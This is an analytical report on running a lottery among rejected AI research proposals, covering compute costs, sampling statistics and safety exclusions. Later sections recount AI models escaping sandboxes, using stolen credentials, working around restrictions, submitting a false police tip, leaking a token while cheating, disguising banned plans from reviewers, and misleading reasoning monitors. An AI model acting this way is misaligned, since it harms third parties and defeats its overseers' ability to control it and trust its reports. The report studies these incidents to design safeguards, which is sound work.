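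It is also unclear how much the directions contributed to the results. The agents read each other's findings and could keep changing their methods, so one that started with a poor idea could finish with a good one. During development, Wen and colleagues tried giving agents specific ideas that Claude had written in advance, and the agents did much worse than with vague directions. Many of the specific ideas sounded principled but didn't work, and agents committed to them wasted effort that they would otherwise have redirected. A company that randomly approves a proposal therefore has to decide whether to test it as a fixed experiment or as a starting point, since a proposal that fails as a fixed experiment could easily succeed if agents are free to change it.

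The 0.97 also comes from a single data set. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so the test data guided their search. When the researchers applied two of the methods to mathematics and coding, the best one worked on both, but the other failed on coding. The method that produced no clear gain on a production model relied on the strong model having clear preferences between answers before any training, and those preferences were too weak on the production data. Overseers can therefore be right to reject an idea for one model or data set but wrong to reject it for another.

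### Human directions that made no difference

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether agents do better when a person chooses where they start. Teams of five agents tried to train small models to stop failures such as deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, contributed 30 ideas covering seven failures. In 30 runs, a team received one of these ideas, had to implement it faithfully and then tried to improve on it. In another 30 runs on the same failures, the agents chose their own direction. The teams did about equally well in both sets of runs.

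For problems with a clear score, then, a human's choice of starting point seems to add little. Overseers' verdicts may still be useful. The researchers in this study wrote their own ideas and never judged the agents' proposals, so the study didn't test whether they could tell good proposals from bad ones.

The design also made it hard to find a difference between guided and unguided runs. Agents in the guided runs could abandon the human idea after giving it a fair try. Agents in both groups read the same survey of published methods, so even the unguided ones had plenty of human direction. Chen and colleagues also compared each team's best result so far over about 150 attempts. A bad starting idea does little damage when a team can make that many attempts, but a proposal that gets only one run would fail if its idea were bad.

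Another experiment in the paper did involve rejections. Chen and colleagues reran the search for two failures, sycophancy and power seeking, with a model as gatekeeper that approved only proposals it rated sufficiently surprising. For sycophancy, the best method closed 34% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 23% without the gatekeeper. For power seeking, the figure was 41% with or without it. By contrast, in a separate audit that simulated conversations with the trained models, the best method from the search with the gatekeeper was much safer on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

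Each of these was a single run, so the differences could be due to chance. But the runs suggest that a gatekeeper can reject many conventional proposals without lowering the best score, possibly because agents can quickly replace a rejected idea. A rejection hurts results only if the rejected idea was better than its replacement, and the success rate among rejected proposals doesn't measure that. A company could estimate this better by also recording what its agents did instead.

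### Why assigned directions helped in only one study

In the weak-to-strong study, directions did seem to matter. Wen and colleagues compared a team of nine agents, each with a different research direction, to a team of nine with none. The team with directions improved faster and finished higher. Its agents also kept exploring different approaches, while the other team's agents converged on a few.

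The contrast with Chen and colleagues' result arises partly because all five agents in a team received the same human idea in the 30 guided runs, which couldn't make them explore more widely. Chen and colleagues therefore ran a further test on jailbreaks. In seven teams the agents had no human idea, in seven they all had the same one, and in seven each agent had a different one.

Starting with different ideas still didn't help. Chen and colleagues measured variety with entropy, which is 0 bits if all recent methods belong to one family and 3 bits if they are spread evenly over eight families. Teams with five ideas started at 1.9 bits and teams with one shared idea at 1.5, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the search, both kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, as were teams given no human ideas. The teams without human ideas had the highest average score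 at the end, though by less than the margin of error.

The kind of problem may explain the rest. Published methods for weak-to-strong supervision worked poorly, so agents had much to gain from trying other approaches. Jailbreaks are better understood, and agents that read the literature could find a good family of methods immediately. Across the ten failures that Chen and colleagues studied, breadth of exploration had no clear relation to performance. Their agents also ran on Claude Opus 4.8 instead of 4.6 and had explicit permission to drop the assigned idea. Seeing each other's results may have drawn them towards the leading method, but the weak-to-strong agents shared results too, so this can't be the whole explanation.

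The weak-to-strong result could also be due to luck. The comparison used one team of each kind, and its agents influenced each other, so it amounts to one observation per condition. When Chen and colleagues repeated runs under identical conditions, the results varied more than they did between versions of the system. Their finding of no benefit is based on far more runs and is more reliable, at least for well-understood problems.

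This loss of variety could undermine randomized approval. If an agent returns to its usual approach within 20 attempts, a lottery could approve an unusual direction and the agent could still end up testing the usual one. The company would then record a success for an idea that nobody had really tried. To prevent this, it could require the central method to stay the same, as Si and colleagues did, or have someone check before labelling that the final method still belongs to the approved direction.

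### Running everything

Some laboratories already run almost every idea their AI systems produce without anyone's approval. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a program that turns ideas from language models into code and tests them in parallel on GPUs. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that, in experiments on training language models from scratch, such a system could carry out more than 90% of the ideas from two Claude 4.5 models. That percentage includes every idea that ran, whether or not it worked. A search guided by the results found a training recipe that reached its target in 19.7 minutes, compared with 35.9 minutes for the standard recipe.

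Others still filter ideas first because testing is expensive. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes an AI system that generated about ten ideas for improving each of several published methods. Researchers removed some after human review and tested others, and one idea per method succeeded. They don't know whether any of the removed ideas would have worked. The paper also cites another system that generated about 5,000 ideas, of which 21 led to real innovations. That figure counts any untested ideas as failures. At that rate, a random draw of 60 ideas would contain no successes about 78% of the time.

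If experiments are small enough to run them all, a company doesn't need a lottery to check its overseers. It could ask them to approve or reject every idea, state their confidence, and then run the whole list. The company would learn how every rejected idea performed, with no sampling error from a lottery. Bansal and colleagues did almost exactly this with AI forecasters, and adding human verdicts would have taken a few days of reading. Such a test wouldn't show how well the same people judge large projects, where a rejected proposal might need months of work. But if their rejections were no better than chance even on small experiments with clear scores, the company would have good reason to doubt them elsewhere.

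## What random approvals cost in compute and time

No laboratory has published the cost of a randomly approved research proposal, but published accounts of automated research give a rough cost per label, ranging from less than $10 to millions of dollars.

### The price of one label

The cheapest labels come from small experiments that a script can score. In Chen and colleagues' study, each training method took about 30 minutes on one H200 GPU, a data-centre chip, and an agent cost roughly $4 an hour in model calls. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would use 240 agent-hours and try about 150 methods, so each attempt would take 1.6 agent-hours and cost about $6 in model calls. The GPU would add about a dollar per attempt at the rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour that *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes for an older chip.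 The whole search would cost about $1,100, excluding the compute needed to score the results.

Wen and colleagues spent about $18,000 on compute and model calls for 800 agent-hours, or $22 per agent-hour. They gave each of nine agents its own direction, so each direction cost about $2,000 and took five days.

Human labour costs more than compute. Si and colleagues gave their researchers three months per idea, and the researchers spent an average of 94 hours on each AI idea and 113 on each human one. At $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, an AI idea cost about $2,500 in pay, excluding compute. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, 94 hours would cost about $14,000.

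Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three commercial coding agents produce 117 computer-science papers for about $1,000, or $9 each. The agents took 4 to 13 hours per paper and spent most of that time on experiments. FARS, a more elaborate automated system, reportedly cost about $1,040 per paper. Meng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *RSIGym*, allowed their agents $500 for each attempt to improve a model's score on a benchmark.

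Companies rarely disclose what a single large experiment costs. The nearest figure is Denain and Wu's estimate that the final training run for Hailuo 02, a video model from the Chinese company MiniMax, cost $18 million, with a 90% interval from $5 million to $51 million. Most research experiments are much smaller.

| What one label involves | Approximate price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One training method on a small model | $8 | Chen and colleagues |
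| One AI-written paper | $9 | Zhang and colleagues |
| One attempt to improve a benchmark score | up to $500 | Meng and colleagues |
| One direction, developed by an agent for five days | $2,000 | Wen and colleagues |
| One AI idea, carried out by a person | $2,500 to $14,000 | Si and colleagues |
| One final training run of a commercial video model | $18 million | Denain and Wu |

Some of these prices are too low, because not every run gives a usable label. Zhang and colleagues judged that about half of the 117 papers rested on experiments that were too limited, for instance a single small data set, so the price per adequately tested idea was closer to $18 than $9. A company would have to repeat the inadequate runs rather than drop them from its sample, since some kinds of idea may be harder to test properly than others. Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Wasted Compute in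 Autoresearch Agents*, found that agents working on tabular data repeatedly fixed the same bugs, which makes a label more expensive. The agents also often failed to tune their methods even with plenty of budget left, which can make a good idea look bad.

### Sixty runs at two prices

In the example with 1,000 proposals, the company drew 60 rejected proposals, and nine succeeded. Suppose each run costs either $2,000, about as much as one of Wen and colleagues' directions, or $1 million, enough to pay for 1,000 GPUs for three weeks at $2 per GPU-hour.

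| | $2,000 per run | $1 million per run |
|---|---|---|
| All 60 runs | $120,000 | $60 million |
| The 51 failures | $102,000 | $51 million |
| Spending per success | $13,000 | $6.7 million |
| Reading the results | $33,000 | $33,000 |

The last row uses Si and colleagues' figures. Their reviewers took 52.5 minutes per review and wrote about four reviews per project, which comes to 220 hours for 60 projects, or $33,000 at $150 an hour. That is small next to a $1 million run, but about 70 times the cost of running 60 of Chen and colleagues' $8 experiments. For small experiments, overseers' time is the main expense unless a script scores the results. Good documentation also helps. Chen and colleagues had their agents describe each method in a short paper before seeing any results. Wen and colleagues say that understanding and checking their agents' solutions took far less time than proposing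 them would have. Someone still has to check for cheating.

The share of a company's budget that a $60 million lottery would take varies widely. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models, and the rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. The lottery would have taken just over 1% of the total, but more than 40% of the $141 million that MiniMax spent in a year. Budgets have grown quickly since then. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If the cost of experiments has grown as fast as budgets, however, a lottery would be no more affordable than before.

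It also matters which team supplies the compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimates that, in one week, safety work used about 6% of research and development compute and AI-driven research used about 12%. If all of that 12% went to approved proposals, adding one random run of the same size for every five approved ones, as in the example, would use another 2.4%, equal to two-fifths of the safety team's share. Taking this compute from the general research budget seems fairer, since the lottery checks decisions about all kinds of research.

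Large runs are slow as well as expensive. A company that set aside 1,000 GPUs for the lottery and ran the 60 three-week experiments one after another would need about three and a half years. By then it would have replaced the AI system several times. It would need 60,000 GPUs to finish all 60 in three weeks.

### Good projects displaced

If a company can buy more compute, it pays the market price for the compute a random run uses. If it can't, it has to cancel or postpone another project, and it loses what that project would have achieved. For each run, the company should count either the price of the compute or the lost work, not both.

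In the example, approved proposals succeeded 40% of the time. If the 60 random runs replaced 60 typical approved ones, the company would gain nine successes and lose 24, for a net loss of 15. It would lose fewer by canceling the 60 approved proposals it liked least. If those succeed 30% of the time, it would lose 18 successes, for a net loss of nine.

Compute is currently scarce. Anthropic describes the market for it as "intensely competitive" in its share prospectus, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute and had revenue of $11.6 billion, or about $2.07 for each dollar of compute. At that average, diverting $60 million of compute from customers would cost about $124 million in revenue. This estimate is crude because the average includes compute that Anthropic used for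 research, and a sensible company would give up its least valuable uses first. Small random runs might displace almost nothing if they fit into the gaps between larger jobs. Denain and Wu note that research hardware is often idle while teams wait or fix bugs.

Zhang and colleagues argue that automated research is limited by agents' ability to design experiments rather than by compute. When they repeated eight topics with one agent, OpenAI's Codex, on much faster chips, its average review score fell from 4.51 to 4.26 out of ten. But this test covered only one agent and 24 papers. In the main study, Codex planned only about six experiments per paper, roughly half as many as the other two agents, so it may not have had much use for faster chips.

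Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *AIM*, which describes a system of the same name that sorts research ideas into groups and decides which to run. They argue that proposing an idea takes few resources and that implementing and verifying it takes most of them. They therefore assign each idea its own resource requirement and limit the total. In their tests, the limits were 60 to 300 experiment runs and 6 to 24 hours per task. If an auditing model finds that a run involved cheating or solved the wrong task, AIM discards the result but still counts the run against the budget. Their view of where resources go is a premise of the design, and they don't report prices to support it.

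The two positions are compatible, since faster chips may not help a single project while 60 projects still take 60 times the resources of one. Choi and colleagues' point matters more for randomized approval because the rejected proposals already exist, so nearly all of the resources go to running them and reading the results.

The project displaced by a random approval would not necessarily have been better. In one round of a task on choosing training data, AIM ran both its top-ranked idea from a group of six and the one it ranked fifth. The top-ranked idea scored 0.119, while the fifth-ranked scored 0.377, which tied the best result so far.

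### When the lottery pays for itself

Let k be the full cost of a random run, including reading time, and let v be the value of a success. Suppose that m of n runs succeed and that the results improve the company's later decisions by an amount D. The lottery is worthwhile if D + mv is greater than nk, which is the same as

D > (n − m)k − m(v − k).

The first term on the right is the cost of the failed runs, and the second is the profit on the successful ones. If each success only repays its own run, better decisions have to be worth more than the cost of all the failures. In the example, that threshold is $102,000 and $51 million, excluding reading time. More valuable successes lower the threshold. If no result would change what the company does, D is zero, and the successes alone have to cover the cost of the lottery.

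Suppose a success is worth four runs. The company should then approve any proposal with more than a 25% chance of success. The 60 random runs produce successes worth 36 runs, so better decisions must be worth at least 24 runs to make up the difference. Suppose also that 200 of the 600 rejected proposals are near misses that succeed 30% of the time, as in an earlier version of the example. If the company learned this and approved all 200 in the next round, its net gain would be worth 40 runs.

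The company might not learn this, however. A draw of 60 would include only about 20 near misses, and their success rate in the sample would be above 25% just under 60% of the time. The expected gain is therefore about 24 runs per round, so the lottery would roughly break even after one round and produce a net gain after that, provided the next round's proposals resembled the last. If the near misses were no better than the other rejected proposals, the company would have nothing to offset its losses except the knowledge that its overseers were right. That could still be valuable if the company was about to let the AI system run proposals without review.

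### Drawing expensive proposals less often

A company can make the lottery cheaper by giving expensive proposals a lower approval probability. Let kᵢ be the cost of proposal i and πᵢ its approval probability. If the company draws each proposal independently, the variance of the weighted estimate is

Σ yᵢ²(1/πᵢ − 1),

and its expected spending is Σ πᵢkᵢ. The company doesn't know the outcome yᵢ in advance, so it uses a forecast mᵢ of yᵢ². Raising πᵢ slightly reduces the expected variance at a rate of mᵢ/πᵢ² and raises spending at a rate of kᵢ. If a dollar reduced the variance more for one proposal than for another, the company could gain by moving money between them. At the best allocation, mᵢ/(πᵢ²kᵢ) is therefore the same for all proposals, which means that

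πᵢ is proportional to √(mᵢ/kᵢ).

If the formula gives a probability above 1, the company always runs the proposal and divides the remaining budget among the others. When the outcome is either success or failure, mᵢ is the predicted chance of success. If one proposal is as promising as another but needs 100 times as much compute, the company draws it a tenth as often, since the square root of 100 is 10.

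Suppose the pool of 600 proposals consists of 500 small ones at $2,000 each and 100 large ones at $200,000 each, and each has a 15% chance of success.

| Draw | Chance for small proposals | Chance for large proposals | Expected spending | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance for all | 10% | 10% | $2.1 million | 4.7 points |
| Cost-aware, same spending | 70% | 7% | $2.1 million | 2.5 points |
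| Cost-aware, same precision | 25% | 2.5% | $750,000 | 4.7 points |

The cost-aware draw is as precise as the simple one for about a third of the money. But in the cheapest version the company would run only two or three large proposals, and each success among them would count 40 times, so it would learn very little about large proposals as a group. If large proposals matter more, the company can score outcomes by value instead of counting successes. If a large proposal costs 100 times as much as a small one and its success is worth ten times as much, both get the same approval probability, because the squared value is also 100 times as high and exactly offsets the cost.

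Chen and colleagues expect research on harder alignment failures to need many long runs, and they suggest training models to forecast which experiments are worth running. Such forecasts could supply mᵢ. A company could also use them to adjust the approval probabilities, which leaves the estimate unbiased as long as no probability is zero. If it ran only the experiments forecast to be worthwhile, it would create a new set of selective labels. Inaccurate forecasts of success or cost make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

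A hard cap on compute or time gives every proposal above it no chance of random approval, so the estimate covers only proposals within the cap.

A cap on spending within each run affects which proposals are labeled successes. When an agent in Meng and colleagues' system uses up its budget, the system stops any training run in progress. Doubling the budget from $500 to $1,000 improved the result in three of the four combinations of agent and benchmark they tried, so some ideas that look like failures at $500 might succeed with more money. A company can still cap each run if it defines success as succeeding within that budget and holds approved proposals to the same limit.

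If the company also wants to know the total bill in advance, it can fix the number of proposals it draws from each price group. In the example, 350 small proposals and seven large ones cost exactly $2.1 million. Drawing proposals until the money ran out would make the recorded probabilities wrong, because the chance of running an expensive proposal would depend on which proposals were drawn before it.

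## Safety costs and the proposals to keep out of the draw

If a random run wastes $2,000 or three weeks, the company can weigh that loss against the labels it gains and do better next quarter. This reasoning doesn't apply to proposals that could cause irreversible harm.

### Agents that try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies an agent that repeatedly acts, observes what happens and receives a reward, in a world it knows almost nothing about. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every world a computer could simulate, its expected rewards eventually approach the best it could get from its current position. This standard is weak because an agent that has already ruined its prospects can still meet it by getting the best rewards that remain possible.

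Even this weak standard forces an agent to keep trying everything. Suppose the agent gives up on some course of action after 1,000 failures. In one possible world, attempt 1,001 would bring the highest possible reward forever, and nothing the agent has seen rules that world out. An agent that has to do well in every possible world can't ignore this, so it tries again, and the same argument applies after the next failure. If one of the things it keeps trying has at least a chance ε of destroying it each time, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most

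(1 − ε)ⁿ,

which approaches zero as n grows. With ε at one in 1,000, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and less than a 1% chance of surviving 5,000. The only other possibility is that the agent loses the ability to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation because an agent in the real world would have to lose many other abilities too.

Much of learning theory avoids this result by assuming that an agent can get from any situation to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Wei's theorem that the best long-run policies always keep some chance of approval avoids it in a similar way, because the only loss from a failed run in that model is c.

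A company doesn't need to do well in every possible world, so it can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example of an agent that sensibly does so. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on, or possibly nothing forever. Trying the uncertain action on the first step raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If it tries that action on step 100 and gets nothing, another attempt would lower the expected value to 0.46 or less, so it stops. The agent may miss a permanent improvement, but Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable when exploration can be fatal.

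### Asking for help

Another solution is to let someone more careful do the exploring. Cohen and colleagues design an agent called Mentee that hands control to a mentor for exploration, and does so more often when exploring is expected to yield more information. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent whose only objective is safety. The agent tries to maximise the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, while asking a mentor a limited number of questions. They prove that, in general, an agent that doesn't ask constantly is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if an agent could learn the mentor's policy in an ordinary setting without catastrophes, it can ask less and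 less often and still end up nearly as safe as the mentor. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend this result to agents that also seek high rewards in a world with irreversible changes, provided the agents can apply what they learn to similar situations.

These results support human approval of AI research, but they don't show that a lottery among rejected proposals is safe. The agents explore safely because they rely on what a mentor does or advises, whereas randomized approval runs some of the proposals that overseers rejected. Its safety therefore depends on overseers removing the dangerous proposals before the draw.

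Cohen and colleagues think that approach would be better than Mentee if the mentor could recognise every dangerous action in time, but they doubt that this is always possible. A mentor may never carry out some dangerous series of actions simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, yet fail to see the danger when an agent suggests it. In AI research, overseers might prevent the harm by accident if they reject such a proposal as strange and unpromising, but a lottery removes that protection.

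### Irreversible harm

Gains and losses of compute add up across runs, so nine successes can make up for 51 failures, but the chances of avoiding catastrophe multiply. If each random run has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing irreversible disaster, a company has a 94% chance of getting through 60 runs safely. At 240 runs a year, the chance is 79% after one year and 9% after ten. The labels from earlier runs improve these odds only if the company uses them to make later runs safer.

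The benefit of a label also comes later, when it helps the company make better decisions. A disaster may leave the company unable to make those decisions, or may harm people outside it who gain nothing from what it learned. If a proposal carries a credible risk of irreversible harm, the company should therefore not enter it in the draw for the sake of the information.

A ban on research that risks irreversible harm should cover only credible risks, because no risk is exactly zero and a ban on any risk would rule out all research. A reasonable test of credibility is whether a reviewer can describe a plausible way for the run to cause lasting harm.

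Giving risky proposals a lower approval probability only postpones the harm. If the company lowers the probability from 10% to 1%, it will run as many risky proposals in ten years as it would otherwise have run in one. At 1%, each label would also count 100 times in the estimate.

### What went wrong in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Fortune (2026), this prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs, and it found three incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet. Anthropic later found a fourth.

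In all four incidents, a Claude model was doing a cybersecurity exercise and had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, described in a September assessment by Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly reasoned that everything was simulated, despite considerable evidence to the contrary. Anthropic believes proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents, but it also considers the models' behaviour misaligned and reckless.

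Harmless assignments also led to unintended actions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) groups further cases into four categories: Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

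Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18, it submitted a form on one of these pages, a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, saying it might have information about a case. The site marked the message as spam and never forwarded it. The police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them in October, more than eleven weeks later. Random selection from an unfiltered list will sometimes pick something sensitive, whether the list contains web pages or research proposals.

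Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in its October report as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. Randomized approval could make this more common because it would let through some proposals that overseers would have rejected because they don't think the work can be done. Agents assigned to those proposals would run into obstacles more often than usual.

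According to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the October report, Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some failures by stating the target, the permitted actions and the network limits more clearly. Anthropic also switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could check its safeguards. A company could require every proposal to state its target, permitted actions and network limits before the draw.

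OpenAI had another escape on September 20, when a research model in a restricted training environment found a gap in the network filter and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026). A monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It also disclosed that another model had published a researcher's access token in a public repository while trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task, a kind of work few overseers would have considered hazardous.

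OpenAI resumed training after moving it to an offline environment. It tested the environment by having its strongest models try to break it. According to the headings of OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, these tests found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between tasks that should have been isolated. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes safeguards for research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the system now stops a job automatically if monitoring detects internet contact, and that staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds.

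### Proposals that mislead the reviewer

Exclusion works only if the proposal describes what the agent will do. Chen and colleagues found 39 cases of cheating (2.4% of methods). Most were attempts to get a better score by rerunning an unchanged method, but in eight cases (0.5% of methods) the agent tried to get a banned plan past the reviewer by disguising it.

None of the eight was trying to cause harm outside the experiment, and none of their methods reached the top three on its leaderboard. They still show that an agent may misdescribe its plans when an honest description would lead to rejection. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so a more determined agent might succeed more often. If three proposals in a pool of 600 (0.5%) concealed a hazard, a 10% draw would select at least one of them about 27% of the time.

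Chen and colleagues' safeguards are a good starting point. One monitor reads the code to check that it follows the rules, and another rejects any method whose code does something materially different from its description. Approval covers only the exact version reviewed, so any edit requires a new review. However, the monitor that found the 39 cases of cheating works after the run, so it can catch a false success in time to remove it from the data but can't prevent harm.

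An agent's explanation can also mislead a monitor. In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that read models' reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Monitors that check actions as they happen and can block them caught the behaviour reliably. Random runs need this kind of monitoring, especially since overseers will have spent less time on a proposal they rejected than on one they planned to supervise.

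### Five categories to exclude

**Effects outside the sandbox.** A sandbox is a computing environment closed off from other systems. Proposals that need live websites, outside accounts or unsuspecting users should stay out of the draw, because the people affected haven't agreed to take part and the company can't undo what happens on their systems. Eligible proposals should also run without internet access, since the theorem-proving case shows that the topic alone is a poor guide to which systems an agent will access.

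**Dual-use biology and cyberattack work.** Dual-use research can help people protect against a danger or cause it. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers cyber offence and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, among other risks. The company running the draw hopes that most randomly approved runs succeed, but success may be what makes a dual-use run dangerous, because it produces a method that others can reuse.

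Biology also has its own legal rules, which change. The US government issued a policy on dual-use research and dangerous pathogens in May 2024, and a year later a presidential order called for its revision or replacement. A company should therefore have someone check the current rules before each draw. Legal permission alone doesn't make a proposal eligible, because rules written for laboratories may not cover what an AI system proposes.

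**Training runs that produce a dangerous model** remain a risk after the experiment ends, because someone could steal or misuse the model, or it could cause harm itself. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches its "Critical" level of capability, even if the company never plans to release it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a coming model might reach that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that companies should have structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run at the frontier, and being selected in a draw can't replace that documentation.

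Proposals to change oversight or evaluation systems that are in use should be kept out of the draw. Altering a monitor, an access rule or the script that scores results could make harm more likely and harder to notice, and it could also corrupt the labels of every other run. The exclusion should not extend to all research on monitoring or evaluation, because that would make a large part of alignment research ineligible.

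**Results that are dangerous to know.** Some experiments are safe to run but produce knowledge that others could misuse, such as a reliable way to evade a common type of monitor. Deleting a model doesn't make staff forget the result, and others may learn where to look just from hearing that a method works. AI companies already act on this kind of concern. Willison (2026) quotes a June statement in which Anthropic said it had limited Claude's usefulness for some work on building frontier language models, partly because recent models can speed up their own development. People disagree about which knowledge is dangerous, so this category probably needs the most judgement.

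### Who decides

The AI system shouldn't decide which of its own proposals are hazardous, and the overseers who rejected them shouldn't decide alone. An overseer who doesn't want to be proved wrong could keep a rejected proposal out of the lottery by calling it dangerous. The company could ask a separate safety group to confirm each exclusion and record its category and reason before the draw. If one overseer's rejections are excluded far more often than everyone else's, someone should find out why.

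Any one reviewer should be able to exclude a proposal, since wrongly excluding it loses one possible label, while wrongly including it could cause lasting harm. Reviewers also catch more hazards this way. If each reviewer notices 80% of hazardous proposals and they make mistakes independently, two reviewers together will notice 96% and three more than 99%. But reviewers with similar training will often miss the same hazards, so the second should preferably be a security specialist or a biologist rather than another machine-learning researcher.

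OpenAI already divides authority over its most serious risks in a similar way. Under its Preparedness Framework, an advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee provides oversight. A lottery with dozens of runs per quarter couldn't send every proposal through that process. The board committee could instead approve the exclusion categories and the exploration rate, and leave individual proposals to the safety group.

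Reviewers should also review the drawn proposals again before launching them. They can examine 60 proposals far more closely than 600, and can read the final code instead of a summary. At this stage they should consider only whether a proposal is hazardous. If they could also drop the ones they found unpromising, they would be repeating the selection that the lottery is meant to check.

### Running a contained version

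Some hazardous proposals have a version that the company can run safely. The agent could work on a copy of a website, a smaller model, or a duplicate of the monitoring system while the original system continues monitoring.

| Excluded proposal | Possible contained version | What the label would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on live websites | Offline copies of the sites | Success on familiar, unchanging pages |
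| Cyberattack research | Practice machines in an offline network | Success against known, simplified targets |
| Trains a dangerous model | A much smaller model, without the hazardous data | Whether the idea works at small scale |
| Changes a monitor in use | A duplicate monitor, reading old records | Accuracy on past behaviour |
| Produces dangerous knowledge | Usually none | – |

Containment also needs testing. The four Anthropic incidents all happened in exercises that were supposed to have no internet connection. A company should check from inside a contained run that it is isolated before giving the agent its task, and shouldn't count on the agent to stop if the isolation fails.

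Losing internet access may harm research less than expected. When Chen and colleagues removed it and reran their search for ways to reduce sycophancy, they detected no loss, whereas removing the initial literature review made the results almost nine percentage points worse. Each condition was run only once, and the literature review had already collected the relevant papers. Even so, the result suggests a library of saved papers could replace live access for some projects.

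The label from a contained run applies only to the contained version and, as with small pilots, the full proposal may turn out differently. A company should define the contained version before the draw, enter it as a separate proposal and report its result separately. It could then run both the contained and full versions of some approved proposals. If the two results agreed in 45 of 50 cases, the company would have some reason to trust contained runs, at least for similar work. This comparison can't include the hazardous proposals, and containment may change those the most.

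Contained runs are even less reliable as evidence of safety. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that two newer models took severely harmful actions roughly 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models took these actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, and Anthropic is cautious about what this implies for the real world. Good behavior in a contained run would leave a similar uncertainty, so it shouldn't be enough to move the full proposal into the draw.

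### How much risk remains

Reviewers will miss some hazards. Suppose that, in the example with 1,000 proposals, the 100 exclusions were all correct but six more hazardous proposals slipped into the pool of 600. The reviewers would have caught 94% of the hazards, which sounds good. The chance that a draw of 60 includes at least one of the six is

1 − (540/600 × 539/599 × … × 535/595) ≈ 0.47.

| Hazardous proposals missed per quarter | Chance of running at least one in a quarter | Chance over four quarters | Chance in a quarter if a second review catches 80% of those drawn |
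|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 34% | 2% |
| 3 | 27% | 72% | 6% |
| 6 | 47% | 92% | 11% |
| 12 | 72% | 99% | 22% |

Running a hazardous proposal doesn't always cause harm, because the sandbox may hold or someone may stop the run in time. But the company should assume that the draw will eventually include a hazardous proposal, and make sure that a single mistake by the reviewers isn't enough to cause a disaster. The second review reduces the risk a lot for little effort. Halving the exploration rate would also roughly halve the risk when the pool contains only a few hazards, but it would halve the number of labels too.

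A clean record provides limited reassurance. If the true incident rate is p, the chance of seeing no incident in 60 independent runs is (1 − p)⁶⁰. This is 5% when p is 4.9%, so 60 runs without an incident are compatible with a rate near 5%, or about three incidents in the next 60. To lower the 95% upper limit on the rate to one in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 runs without an incident, which would take more than 12 years at 60 per quarter.

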